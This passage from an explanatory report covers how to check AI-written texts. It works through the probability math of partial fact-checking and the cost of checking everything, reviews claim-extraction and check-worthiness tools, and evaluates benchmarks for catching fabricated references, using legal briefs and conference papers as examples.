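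**q = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)**

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b claims from n. The numerator counts the choices that miss every false claim. If the text had a probability p of being reliable before the check, the probability that it is reliable after passing is

**PVP = p / (p + (1 − p)·q)**

PVP stands for "predictive value of pass." Here p refers to the whole text, whereas in the decision rule it was the chance that a single claim is wrong.

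Suppose that a text of 10 claims has an even chance of being reliable and contains two false claims if it isn't. Of the 252 ways to pick five claims to check, 56 miss both errors, so q, the probability that an unreliable text passes, is 0.22. A pass therefore raises the probability that the text is reliable from 50% to 82%. In a text of 80 claims, also with two false claims if it is unreliable, checking five misses both errors 88% of the time. A pass then raises the probability only to 53%, which is hardly worth the effort.

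The table shows how many claims someone would have to check to reach a given level of reliability. Bańka and Chudziak give the 80% and 90% budgets for 10 and 80 claims, and the other entries follow from their formulas.

| Claims in the text | Reliability after five pass | Checks for 80% | Checks for 90% | Checks for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 20 | 64% | 10 | 13 | 18 |
| 40 | 57% | 20 | 27 | 36 |
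| 80 | 53% | 40 | 53 | 72 |

The last column is the best argument for checking everything. To be 99% sure of a text, the checker has to examine nine-tenths of its claims, whatever its length. That assumes an unreliable text contains two false claims. If it contains only one, the checker has to examine every claim in an 80-claim text.

How sure someone needs to be depends on the stakes. If accepting a reliable text gains V and accepting an unreliable one loses L, accepting makes sense only when PVP, the probability that a text that passes the check is reliable, is at least L/(V + L). If the text is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable before the check, then q, the chance that an unreliable text passes, can be no higher than V/L. For an 80-claim text, accepting without a check makes sense if the loss equals the gain. If the loss is ten times the gain, 55 claims need checking, and if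 it is a hundred times the gain, 72 do.

Each true claim added to a text makes a fixed number of random checks less likely to find an error. Bańka and Chudziak tested this with claims from FEVEROUS, a collection that people have labeled as supported or not. For each setting, they built 1,000 reliable and 1,000 unreliable texts and ran 20 random checks on each. When unreliable texts contained two errors, increasing the length from 10 claims to 80 raised the share of all texts, reliable and unreliable, that passed five checks from 61% to 94%. Passing therefore became much weaker evidence that a text was reliable.

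The close match between these results and the formulas is expected, because the researchers drew the claims at random and used the existing labels as a perfect checker. The experiment confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show what real AI-written documents are like. Bańka and Chudziak acknowledge that errors in those documents may cluster and that some matter far more than others. Under their model, a brief with two wrong docket dates is no better than one with two misstated holdings.

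The effect also depends on errors being rare. When a fifth of the claims in every unreliable text were false, so that longer texts had more errors, reliability after a pass fell only from 82% to 76%. A few checks tend to expose a text with many errors. Partial checking does worst on long texts that are almost entirely right, and good models increasingly write such texts.

If unreliable texts usually contain more than one error, finding one is evidence that there are others. A lawyer who finds a fake case in a brief should therefore correct it and check more of the brief, even if they had planned to stop.

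### When the skipped claims are the hard ones

Bańka and Chudziak assume that the checker picks claims at random. Software that checks whatever it can doesn't pick at random, because it always skips the same kinds of claims. The next calculation, which isn't in their paper, extends their model to this case.

Suppose a brief makes 40 claims. Software can check 25 of them and does so without error, and nobody checks the other 15. As before, the brief has an even chance of being reliable and contains two false claims if it isn't. If errors are equally likely to fall on any claim, then

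**q = (15 × 14) / (40 × 39) = 0.135**

and PVP is 0.88. This is exactly what a random check of 25 claims would give. Choosing the easy claims costs nothing if errors are spread evenly.

If both errors are among the 15 unchecked claims, the brief always passes, just as a reliable brief would. The pass therefore provides no information, and PVP stays at 0.5 after 25 successful checks. Most real cases probably lie somewhere in between. If each false claim independently has a 60% chance of being among the 15, q is 0.36 and PVP is about 0.74. At 80%, PVP falls to 0.61.

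A few hard checks can then be worth more than all the easy ones. Suppose both errors are among the 15, and the lawyer checks five of those claims, chosen at random, against their sources. If all five hold up, PVP rises from 0.50 to 0.70. If the lawyer checks ten and all hold up, it rises to 0.91.

The lookups are still worth doing, because they take few resources and the lawyer can fix any error they find. But it is a mistake to treat 25 passes as evidence about the other 15 claims, and this may become a bigger problem as models improve. If models stop inventing cases before they stop misreading them, a larger share of the remaining errors will be in the claims that the software skips, and a clean report will be less informative than it is now.

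### What full checking costs

Checking every claim in an answer used to require paying people. In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google described SAFE, a system that split a long answer into single facts and had a language model search Google for evidence on each one. It cost about $0.19 an answer, compared with $4 for human raters. SAFE agreed with the raters on 72% of about 16,000 facts. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE correct in 76.

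SAFE is now old, but newer, narrower checks are also cheap. At the rate Tong and colleagues paid for their reference checker, checking 40 scholarly references would cost 14 cents. At that price, it makes little sense to decide which references to check, because deciding would cost more than checking.

These figures are for claims that a search or a database can settle. They don't measure the work needed to find out whether *Harlow* really allows lost profits for delay alone. Reading all 40 cases would take a working week at about an hour each. With the invented figures from the decision rule, reading them was worthwhile when each case had $10,000 at stake, but it wouldn't be at $500.

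A lawyer may also underestimate the stakes, because other people bear some of the loss. In *Del Biaggio v. Bansen* (July 2026), a California appeals court found invented quotations in an opening brief. Reason's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026) reproduces part of the decision. The lawyer argued that the errors had caused no prejudice, but the court disagreed, saying that misrepresentations of the law waste the time of the court and the opposing lawyers, who have to correct them.

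Sanctions can make a lawyer take those costs into account, but only if they are large enough. The court in *Del Biaggio* fined the lawyer $1,500. For a lawyer who cared only about avoiding such a fine, reading a case would pay, at the invented error rates, only if a misstatement had at least a 70% chance of leading to the fine. If the penalty were instead the loss of an appeal worth $100,000, a chance of just over 1% would be enough. This may be why the penalties in the new rules include ending the case.

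### Promising to check everything

The main practical objection is that people often don't do what these rules require. According to his declaration, the lawyer in *Del Biaggio* already had an office policy requiring "human verification of all outputs using primary sources." He used AI to add material to the brief during breaks in another trial, and asked his paralegal to verify the quotations. She had checked an earlier draft and, after a brief exchange, thought he had checked the additions himself, but nobody had.

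The court said the plan would have been inadequate even if it had worked. Under the California bar's guidance, a lawyer must review all AI output, and under an earlier decision, lawyers have a duty to read the authorities they cite. The court also thought the lawyer should have been suspicious, because the invented quotations matched exactly what he wanted to argue, yet he hadn't found them when he researched the same issue for the trial court. He didn't withdraw them until a few days before oral argument, more than three months after learning of the problem.

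A lawyer's promise to check more carefully in future doesn't always help much. A federal judge in Connecticut fined a lawyer $3,500 for two motions full of AI errors in a trademark dispute, according to Law360's *Conn. Atty To Fork Over $3,500 For AI Errors*. The lawyer expressed remorse and promised to change how he verified his work, but the judge still found that he had acted in bad faith.

The software researcher Martin Monperrus thinks such failures are inevitable. A model can draft fifty papers in the time a careful reader needs to evaluate one. He argues that people who have to check more than they can read burn out, cut corners and end up approving things unread. A duty to check everything could then do harm, because a judge would take a signed certificate to mean that someone had read the cases when nobody had. Monperrus concludes that automated systems should check the work AI produces.

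In *Del Biaggio*, software that searched for every quotation in the final brief would probably have flagged the invented ones, however late the lawyer added them. It wouldn't have mattered that he was busy with another trial, or that his paralegal misunderstood him. A firm could set its filing system to block a brief until the software has checked the exact document the court will receive. This is a better safeguard than a policy that relies on people remembering who checked what.

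But automation saves less work than it seems to. Suppose it takes three minutes to look up a case by hand and search it for a quotation. Doing that for 40 cases takes two hours, and reading them takes another 40 hours. Software could save nearly all of the two hours, but 95% of the work would remain. Linking each claim to the paragraph that supports it would save much more. At the earlier invented price of $2 a paragraph, the lawyer could check all 40 holdings for $80, but would catch only 60% of the misstatements. That is a good way to check a research memo, but it would be a risky way to meet a duty to read the authorities.

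Having a second model read every case in full would go further and might catch many misstatements. A lawyer with a long brief should probably do it, but it wouldn't satisfy the Tenth Circuit, which requires a person to confirm that the cases support the arguments. That requirement would look wasteful if models became better than lawyers at this kind of reading. For now, it has the advantage of making someone who can lose their license responsible for the answer.

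Monperrus's argument also assumes that people have to review whatever a model produces, but a lawyer doesn't have to file a brief just because a model wrote it. Bańka and Chudziak suggest that organizations either increase checking in line with the number of claims or limit the length of what they publish. At an hour per case, someone with ten hours can read every case in a brief that cites ten, but only a quarter of the cases in a brief that cites 40.

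## Can a system recognise the claims that are checkable and matter most?

Anyone who checks only some of an answer's claims has to sort them first. The earlier table listed the bakery memo's eight claims separately, but a real memo is several pages of prose, and a single sentence may combine a date, a legal rule and an opinion. Software has to find the claims in that prose, work out which are checkable, and estimate how much harm each would do if it were wrong. A mistake at any of these steps may keep a claim from reaching a checker.

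### Splitting an answer into claims

FActScore, the Wikipedia-based tool from 2023, first splits a text into short statements, each containing one piece of information. It treats every statement as checkable. This works well enough for the biographies it was built for, since almost every sentence in a biography states a fact. Google's SAFE reused FActScore's instructions, so it also treats every statement as checkable.

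Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) report in *VERISCORE* that, on other kinds of text, SAFE extracted "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number" as facts to check. It also turned one remark about a museum into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place." Trivial truths like these can make an answer look more accurate than it is.

The tool VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which its developers define as describing "a single event or state with all necessary modifiers" to identify the real people, places and events involved. It skips advice, fiction and opinions. It keeps "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" as one claim, which counts as supported only if the founder, the year and the place are all right. The model that extracts the claims also reads up to three sentences before the current one and one after it, so it can replace "he" with a name.

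Three people compared VeriScore's claims with SAFE's on 120 texts and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of their 360 judgments. VeriScore also adapted to the kind of text, finding about two claims per sentence in biographies but only three per hundred sentences in short stories.

VeriScore can recognise a statement that could be true or false, but the evidence needed to check it may still be hard to find. When annotators compared 320 of VeriScore's claims with Google results, the results supported 55% of them, contradicted 3% and left 42% unresolved. Some claims were too vague, such as one about a 2019 review of nicotine research that didn't say which review. For others, the results confirmed the separate parts but not the connection between them.

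### One sentence, three tools

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents Claimify, a Microsoft Research tool that also deals with ambiguity. Suppose the bakery's memo contains this sentence: "The landmark 2005 decision in *Harlow* lets a buyer recover lost profits for delay alone, so the bakery has a strong case." The table shows the results of applying each tool's rules to this sentence by hand.

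| Tool and step | Likely result |
|---|---|
| FActScore | "*Harlow* is a decision." "*Harlow* is a landmark." "*Harlow* dates from 2005." "A buyer can recover lost profits for delay alone." "The bakery has a strong case." |
| VeriScore | "The 2005 decision in *Harlow v. Dunmore Freight* lets a buyer recover lost profits for delay alone." |
| Claimify, selection | Removes "landmark" and "so the bakery has a strong case" as opinions |
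| Claimify, disambiguation | Finds only one plausible reading and keeps the sentence |
| Claimify, decomposition | "*Harlow* [a court case] dates from 2005." "*Harlow* [a court case] lets a buyer recover lost profits for delay alone." |

The brackets mark details that Claimify inferred from the surrounding text, which are less reliable than what the sentence states.

The memo might also say that "*Harlow* and *Pike* allowed lost profits and storage costs," which could mean that both cases allowed both or that each allowed one. Claimify checks whether readers who had seen the rest of the text would probably agree on a reading. If not, it drops the whole sentence, including any clear parts. This happened to at most 5.4% of sentences in tests. Dropping them is reasonable when the aim is to score a model fairly, but a lawyer would want to see an unclear sentence about two precedents. A checking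 tool should label it unresolved and show it to someone.

Metropolitansky and Larson compared the tools on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot. Three people labeled the 6,490 sentences in those answers, and 63% contained a factual claim. A finer test split each sentence into details and measured how many of the verifiable ones appeared in the extracted claims.

| Tool | Sentences sorted correctly | Verifiable details kept | Unverifiable details left out |
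|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 91.8% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| VeriScore | 79.0% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| SAFE | 65.0% | 87.4% | 26.2% |

SAFE keeps nearly everything, including opinions. VeriScore keeps fewer uncheckable claims, but it misses almost half of the checkable content. Claimify does well on both measures, although its own developers ran the comparison. The figures for details cover only the 81% of sentences where labels from GPT-4o, now an old model, matched human labels, so they probably leave out some of the harder cases.

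A detail that the extractor loses never reaches a checker. The citation lookup in the decision rule had an invented detection rate of 95%. If errors are as common in the lost details as elsewhere, extracting claims with Claimify before such a check would lower the share of errors caught to 83%, and using VeriScore would lower it to 53%.

Claims can also lose their context during extraction. If the software shortened the memo's sentence to "*Harlow* lets a buyer recover lost profits," the claim might pass even though the original was wrong about "delay alone." Metropolitansky and Larson tested for this by restoring as much context as possible to each claim and checking it again. When they used Google for evidence, the verdict changed for 11.5% of Claimify's claims. For another 7.9%, the verdict stayed the same, but the original evidence did not support the fuller claim.

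People don't fully agree on what is verifiable either. The three annotators' agreement score was 0.44 in their first practice round and 0.72 in the final one, after they had discussed their disagreements, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A tool that matches such labels 92% of the time probably can't improve much on this test.

### Checkable and worth checking

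Fact-checkers at news organizations can't investigate every factual statement a politician makes, so researchers have built software to pick out the ones worth checking. ClaimBuster, which began with US presidential debates, sorted sentences into those with no factual claim, those with a trivial one, and those with one important enough to check. CheckThat!, an annual research competition, set a similar task from 2018 to 2024.

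In *MultiCW*, Hyben, Kula and colleagues (2026) count a claim as worth checking if it is disputed, comes from someone influential, could change what people think or do, or matters for public policy, health or safety. They exclude matters of taste, trivia, common knowledge and claims that would do little damage if false. One of their examples of a claim not worth checking is "The shop on 5th Street closes at 9 PM," which anyone could check by phoning the shop.

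A claim therefore needs separate labels for whether it is checkable and whether it is worth checking. The table gives an example of each of the four combinations. Three are from Hyben and colleagues, and the fourth is advice from the bakery's memo.

| | Worth getting right | Not worth the effort |
|---|---|---|
| **Checkable** | "The COVID-19 vaccine alters your DNA." | "The shop on 5th Street closes at 9 PM." |
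| **Not checkable** | The bakery should refuse the $40,000 settlement. | "Chocolate ice cream is the best flavor." |

A single yes-or-no label for check-worthiness marks both the settlement advice and the statement about ice cream as "not worth checking". That suits a newsroom, which couldn't publish a verdict on either, but it would be a bad way to sort a legal memo because the lawyer would see that label beside the most consequential sentence.

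Checkability is the less subjective of the two labels. Li, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga (2026) point out in *ContextClaim* that ideas of what is important vary between institutions and regions and change over time, whereas a statement either makes a factual assertion that evidence could test or doesn't. But the wording alone may not be enough to tell whether a statement is checkable. For example, "Phineas and Ferb would have made the vaccine by now" looks like a claim about two scientists to a reader who doesn't know that they are cartoon characters.

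One system looks up the names in a statement on Wikipedia, and a language model summarizes what it finds before another model decides whether the statement is checkable. The best versions correctly classified 79% of tweets on COVID-19 and 86% of sentences from political speeches and debates. Labelling everything checkable would have been correct for 59% of the tweets and 64% of the political sentences. The summaries for 3,324 tweets cost about $5, but they didn't always help, because many of the political sentences contained no name to look up and some models did worse with the extra text.

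How well systems identify claims worth checking depends heavily on the language and the data. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 1 on Check-Worthiness Estimation* (Hasanain, Suwaileh and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the last competition to include this task. Deciding whether a text was worth checking involved questions such as whether it contained a verifiable factual claim and whether it could be harmful. The best F1 scores were 0.80 for English debates, 0.73 for Dutch tweets and 0.57 for Arabic tweets.

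The competition's overview doesn't give a figure for how often annotators agreed. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) concludes that check-worthiness labels for political speeches are much more subjective than labels for rumors on Twitter or for Wikipedia sentences that need a citation. Some of these systems' apparent errors may therefore reflect disagreement between annotators.

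Hyben and colleagues got higher scores on a much larger collection. Small models trained for the task were right 92% of the time, compared with 79% for the best of 15 general language models, all of them now old. The general models' scores also depended on the prompt. The same change of prompt raised one model's score from 59% to 75% and lowered another's from 73% to 65%.

The 92% accuracy probably overstates how well the trained models recognise claims worth checking. In the formal half of the collection, those claims came from fact-checking articles and all the others came from Wikipedia, so a model could do well by recognising an encyclopedia's style. On informal text, accuracy was 87% or 88%. The collection is also split about evenly between claims worth checking and other claims. If only a tenth of the claims in a real document were worth checking, and a classifier got 92% of each group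 right, only 56% of the claims it flagged would be worth checking.

*The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) still describes check-worthiness, or deciding whether a claim deserves human effort, as the first step in fact-checking, but this year's competition has no task for it. Software that judges check-worthiness would need new criteria for a model's private answers anyway. A late delivery of ovens doesn't matter to public policy, but the bakery could lose its case over a mistake about it.

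### Ranking claims by the harm they could do

Another way to rank claims is by what happens if someone believes them. For *Misinformation as a Harm* (2023), Sehat, Li and colleagues interviewed 23 professional fact-checkers in 15 countries. All prioritized claims that could lead to physical harm, such as a rumor that provokes a mob or puts people off a vaccine. But few had a fixed procedure, and most relied on their own judgment and discussions with colleagues.

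Sehat and colleagues used their findings to write a questionnaire with five dimensions: social fragmentation, actionability, believability, likelihood of spread and exploitativeness. Fragmentation and spread hardly apply to a memo with one reader, but the settlement advice would rank near the top on actionability and believability, because the owner can act on it the same day and has no easy way to see that it is wrong.

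The fact-checkers also stressed local knowledge. A false claim about vaccines may be urgent in a country where many people hesitate to get vaccinated, and less urgent where people are waiting for supplies. One interviewee thought a doctored photo of Mike Tyson in an anti-vaccine shirt could reinforce a harmful campaign, though by itself it looks like a joke. Software that rates one sentence at a time would miss both the local situation and the wider campaign.

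Medical research has gone further in scoring how much harm a model's answer could do. In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, Doshi (2026) looks for six kinds of risky language in answers to patients: instructions about treatment, warnings against combining drugs, doses, advice about how urgently to seek care, mentions of high-risk drugs, and confident claims with no hedging. Three language models rate each kind from 0 to 5 by how much harm could follow if the patient acted on it. "Stop your insulin" is a 5, and a suggestion to try a saline rinse is a 1. The answer's overall score is its highest rating instead of the total, so an answer with one dangerous instruction scores higher than an answer with many low-risk remarks.

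This improves on the method in Doshi's *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which added up hand-set weights for risky words and phrases. Doshi acknowledged that such a list could miss subtle dangers and overstate the risk of harmless sentences.

Doshi used the newer method to compare risk (how dangerous an answer's language is) with factual accuracy in 300 answers from six small models. The two were almost uncorrelated, at −0.065 on a scale from −1 to 1, with a plausible range of −0.18 to 0.05.

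The result is weaker evidence about false claims than it sounds. Doctors listed the facts that a good answer to each question must contain, and Doshi's "hallucination rate" is the share of those facts that an answer failed to support. An answer could therefore score badly without making a false statement. The study shows that leaving out essential facts and using risky language are separate problems. It doesn't show whether an answer's false claims are more or less dangerous than its true ones, or whether the dangerous ones are easy to check.

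The three models also agreed with each other mainly on the four kinds of risk that have clear verbal signs, such as doses. On the agreement scale used for Claimify's annotators, they scored between 0.53 and 0.71 for these kinds, but 0.31 or lower for high-risk drugs and overconfident claims, which require clinical judgment. Models may also weigh mistakes differently from people. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025), people's ratings of color errors differed by about 20 points from their ratings of the type of error used for comparison, while GPT-4o's differed by only about 2 points.

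No ranking of claims can catch a claim that the model left out. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of AI systems on medical consultations, individual models made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, while doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37%. Most of the severe errors were omissions, such as a test or treatment that the model should have recommended. Similarly, all eight claims in the bakery memo could be correct, but its advice to refuse $40,000 could still be terrible if the contract capped damages at the price of the ovens and the memo didn't mention the cap.

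In law, the harm from an error depends heavily on the claim's role in the case. If the bakery's deadline to respond runs from the day the supplier filed its motion, a wrong docket date in the memo could lose the case, yet a system that judged sentences by their wording would probably rank that date as the least important claim. The holding in *Harlow* matters a great deal if no other case supports the argument, and much less if five others do. A model would need the whole file to work out each claim's role, which the lawyer already knows. Measures of the model's uncertainty don't capture that role either.

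### What people ask to have checked

Research on check-worthiness mostly reflects what journalists and researchers consider important. Ghafouri, Sallami and colleagues (2026), in *What do people want to fact-check?*, instead studied what ordinary people choose to check. They recruited 1,025 participants online, kept the 457 who passed an attention check, and asked them to submit statements they were unsure about to an AI fact-checking app. The participants submitted 2,473 claims, about five each.

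A language model judged that records, data or observation could directly settle 64.3% of the claims, and that another 14.3% needed expert interpretation. It classed the remaining 21.4% as unverifiable, mostly because they were moral judgments, speculation or matters of taste. It put 85% of claims with statistics in the directly checkable group, but judged that 47% of claims about causes needed interpretation. People asked most often about science and technology (22%), politics (19%) and lifestyle and entertainment (16%).

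Ghafouri and colleagues then sorted 2,500 claims from FEVER, a widely used test for fact-checking software whose claims come from Wikipedia.

| | Claims people submitted | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Directly checkable | 64% | 96% |
| Needs interpretation | 14% | 1% |
| Unverifiable | 21% | 3% |
| Lifestyle and entertainment | 16% | 63% |
| Health and medicine | 14% | 2% |

A system that handled only directly checkable claims would look almost complete on FEVER, but would have no good answer for more than a third of what these people asked. The app scored such claims anyway, giving the unverifiable ones an average truth score of 0.40 out of 1, which a user could easily read as "probably false." For a moral judgment, it would have been more honest to explain that no evidence could settle the question.

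The exact shares are uncertain because no person checked the model's labels. The instructions also gave the same two examples, a new minimum wage law and the population of Texas, for both "direct" and "indirect" claims. When in doubt between "indirect" and "unverifiable," the model had to choose "unverifiable" unless the claim clearly referred to something measurable or to expert research. It also had to label a prediction about who will run for president in 2028 "unverifiable," although anyone will be able to check it by then. The true share of claims that nobody could ever settle may well be lower than 21%. These problems can't fully explain the large gap with FEVER, since the same model sorted both collections with the same instructions.

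### Whether checkability and stakes go together

None of these studies rated the same claims for both checkability and stakes, so the relationship between the two mostly has to be inferred. Some dangerous claims are easy to check. Reference books list a drug's maximum dose, and a docket date takes a minute to find. But some of the fact-checkers Sehat and colleagues interviewed considered a claim more urgent when the public had little reliable information about it, such as when a new strain of COVID-19 had just appeared. That lack of information also makes the claim harder to check. These fact-checkers also avoided some conspiracy theories because nobody could settle them, even if many people believed them.

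My best guess from this evidence is that how easy a claim is to check is weakly related to how much it matters, and that the relationship varies by field. Even if there were no relationship, checking only the easy claims would be a problem. Suppose a legal memo has ten claims. Five are easy to check, and an error in either of two critical claims could lose the case. If ease and importance are unrelated, checking the five easy claims will cover one of the critical claims on average. But in 22% of such memos it will cover neither, and the lawyer will have five reassuring results about claims that hardly matter.

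Software that discards claims it judges unimportant can cause more important errors to be missed. If a filter that recognises 80% of important claims were added to Claimify and the lookup, the share of important errors caught would fall from 83% to 67%, assuming the filter's mistakes are unrelated to Claimify's. Using the filter only to decide the order of checking is safer, because an important claim it misjudges moves down the list but stays on it.

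Software is fairly good at recognizing which statements have a checkable form, and it can search for the evidence to find out whether it exists. It is much worse at judging how much a claim matters, because that depends on what the reader plans to do with the answer. A lawyer using the answer in a case, for example, could take a couple of minutes to mark the three or four claims the case depends on, and the software could then work out how to check each one.

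## How well software catches references that do not exist

Whether a cited work exists is one of the easiest things to check in a model's answer, because public databases record most published work. If checking effort should go where checking is easy, it ought to be most useful here. Scholarly references are a better test of this than court citations, because researchers have built large collections of real and fabricated references, and several conferences now screen for fabricated ones.

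### Fabricated references in published papers

*HALLMARK* reports that GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, found fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted by the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference. All 53 had passed peer review. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (Ali and Elawady, 2026) reports that an audit published in *The Lancet* covered 2.5 million biomedical papers and found more than 4,000 fabricated references in studies published between January 2023 and February 2026, or about one for every 600 papers. *The Lancet* has since published an erratum to the audit.

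The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) used software to compare the references in its 2026 submissions with bibliographic databases and web search results. ICLR (2026) reports that the software often flagged real references, such as papers whose non-English titles had been translated into English by the authors citing them. Area chairs, who each oversee the reviews of a group of submissions, looked at the flags first, and then the program chairs checked every flagged reference by hand. At least three people examined each submission with a flag. The conference rejected every submission with a confirmed fabrication, without further review, and let authors appeal. It says these rejections partly explain why it rejected more submissions at that stage than in past years.

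ICLR (2025) warned that reviewers who post hallucinated references break its code of ethics and could have their own submissions rejected. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) also made hallucinated references grounds for rejection at its 2026 conference.

### How often models invent references

Models writing from memory invent references far more often than these audits suggest. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* tested ten models, all now old, and found that between 11.4% (GPT-5-mini) and 56.8% (Claude Haiku 4.5) of their references were invented. Those rates are somewhat too high, because a second model with web search found that 8 of 75 sampled "hallucinated" references were real. All ten models did 12 to 24 percentage points worse when asked for recent work than for foundational work. None gave a formal citation unless asked for one. Agreement between models was a useful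 sign, since 95.6% of the works that at least three of them cited were real.

Zhao and colleagues found that the wording of a request greatly affected how many references their software could confirm. They asked four older models for references on 144 questions, and the software confirmed 38% of Claude Sonnet's references and 24% of GPT-4o's. When the request also limited the years of publication, usually to the last five or so, the figures fell to 12% and 2%. Nearly all the references were still dated within the limit, so checking the dates would have found little wrong. Asking for a survey of related work raised Claude Sonnet's figure to 48%. When the request combined the date limit, the survey format and an instruction not to claim access to training documents, the software confirmed 0.5% of GPT-4o's references.

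The base rate of fabricated references depends heavily on where the list comes from. In a list that an older model wrote from memory, half the references might be fabricated. In published papers the rate is tiny, because authors find most of their references themselves. GPTZero found about 100 fabricated citations in NeurIPS papers. If each accepted paper had 50 references, about 0.04% of all the references were fabricated citations that GPTZero found.

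### What HALLMARK tested

*HALLMARK*, a benchmark from July 2026 that its researchers have since revised, contains 2,526 references, 1,036 real and 1,490 false. The real ones come mostly from five machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. The researchers made most of the false ones by altering real references or having a model invent new ones. They took another 108 from audits and other documented incidents.

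The false references contain 14 types of error. The table shows how many of 72 real cases the researchers assigned to each type, and how often two checkers caught that type. The checkers are GPT-5.1, working from memory, and bibtex-updater, a free program that uses fixed rules to compare references with several databases.

| What is wrong | Real cases, of 72 | GPT-5.1 caught | bibtex-updater caught |
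|---|---|---|---|
| The whole reference is invented but realistic | 40 | 93% | 100% |
| The DOI leads nowhere | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| Real authors, invented title | 8 | 89% | 100% |
| Title off by a word or two | 5 | 58% | 88% |
| Wrong journal or conference | 4 | 85% | 45% |
| Wrong authors | 3 | 45% | 99% |
| Real DOI, other details invented | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Invented journal or conference | 0 | 100% | 44% |
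| Placeholder authors, such as "John Doe" | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Date in the future | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Preprint cited as a published paper | 0 | 74% | 68% |
| Details merged from several papers | 0 | – | 100% |
| Preprint with the wrong venue and year | 0 | – | 61% |
| Authors left out | 0 | – | 22% |

The last three rows are extra types that the researchers could not trace to a real case, and they left these types out of their comparison with GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 scored high partly because it flagged so many references, including 41% of the real ones. Many of bibtex-updater's misses are references it left undecided, which the scoring counts as passes.

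More than half of the real cases were wholly invented references, and software catches those almost every time. Small changes to real references are harder to catch. *CiteCheck* found the same pattern in physics, where its F1 score was 98.3 for invented papers and 81.7 for real papers with wrong details.

*HALLMARK* also gives each reference's results on six tests: whether the DOI works, the title exists, the authors match, the venue is right, all the fields are filled in, and the databases agree. One example changes the title of a famous paper, "Attention Is All You Need," to "Attention Is All You Want." The altered reference fails the tests of title and database agreement but passes the other four, so a program that looked up only the DOI would accept it. The researchers acknowledge that only about three of the six tests help distinguish one type of error from another.

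The next table gives the main results on 1,119 of the references. The last column shows what precision would be if 2% of references were fabricated.

| Checker | False references caught | Real references flagged | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, from memory | 90.6% | 15.4% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, from memory | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10% |
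| GPT-5.1, from memory | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, from memory | 91.1% | 70.2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 with database search | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, free to call bibtex-updater | 99.0% | 43.1% | 4% |
| bibtex-updater alone | 82.0% | 5.1% | 25% |
| Cascade: bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35% |

In the cascade, bibtex-updater first labels each reference as verified, hallucinated or uncertain. Only the uncertain ones go to a language model, which can make up to five searches. In the last row, any reference that neither stage could settle is counted as fabricated.

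The researchers designed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark, so they treat its results and the cascade's as an upper limit. The choice of real references also favors programs that look things up, because a real reference usually had to have a title that appeared in at least two databases to be included.

The first stage, bibtex-updater, sent 237 references to Claude Sonnet, which cleared only two of them. Flagging all 237 without asking the model would have given almost the same result. In this collection, a reference that bibtex-updater couldn't confirm was nearly always false, but that won't be true where the databases have more gaps.

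All the models in the table have successors. In October 2026, Ali and Elawady tested models on a set of 100 references from student dissertations, in which they had planted 10 invented references and corrupted the details of 10 others. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all 10 invented references and Gemini Flash 3.5 flagged 9. The test is small, and the researchers don't report how many of the 80 untouched references the models flagged, which would have been more informative.

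### False alarms at a realistic base rate

Suppose a conference receives 10,000 references, of which 200 are fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.6, working from memory, catches 183 of them but also flags 1,578 (16.1%) of the 9,800 real ones, so only about 10% of its flags are correct. The cascade catches 198 and raises 363 false alarms, so about 35% of its flags are correct. On references that the researchers had held back, the cascade flagged 5.8% of the real ones. At that rate, about 26% of its flags would be correct.

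Because there are so many real references, lowering the cascade's false-positive rate from 3.7% to 2.7% would spare people 98 pointless investigations, while raising its detection rate from 99% to 100% would catch two more fabrications.

The researchers estimate that a conference the size of NeurIPS receives half a million references, and that eight copies of bibtex-updater running in parallel could check them in about 42 hours. But at a base rate of 2%, the cascade would flag about 18,000 real references. At ten minutes each, clearing them would take one person 3,000 hours, and ICLR had at least three people look at each flagged paper.

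Authors would notice the false alarms too. If false alarms were independent, a paper with 50 genuine references would have an 85% chance of getting at least one from the cascade. In practice they cluster in certain papers, so fewer papers would be affected, but some would get several. A false alarm can lead to an accusation against a named person, while missing a fabricated reference leaves the conference no worse off than before it started checking.

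Even a base rate of 2% may be too high for conference submissions. *HALLMARK* checked some real submissions and found a rate indistinguishable from zero. At the 0.04% suggested by the NeurIPS audit, about 1% of the cascade's flags would be correct. If handling a flag costs $5, the figure invented earlier, the cascade is worth running at a base rate of 2% when a fabricated reference does more than about $14 of damage. At 0.04%, the damage would have to exceed about $470.

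The same checker suits an author much better. An author with 50 references would get about two false alarms from the cascade, and could probably clear them in minutes because they know the papers. If a model helped write the list, nonexistent references are more common, so a larger share of the flags will be right.

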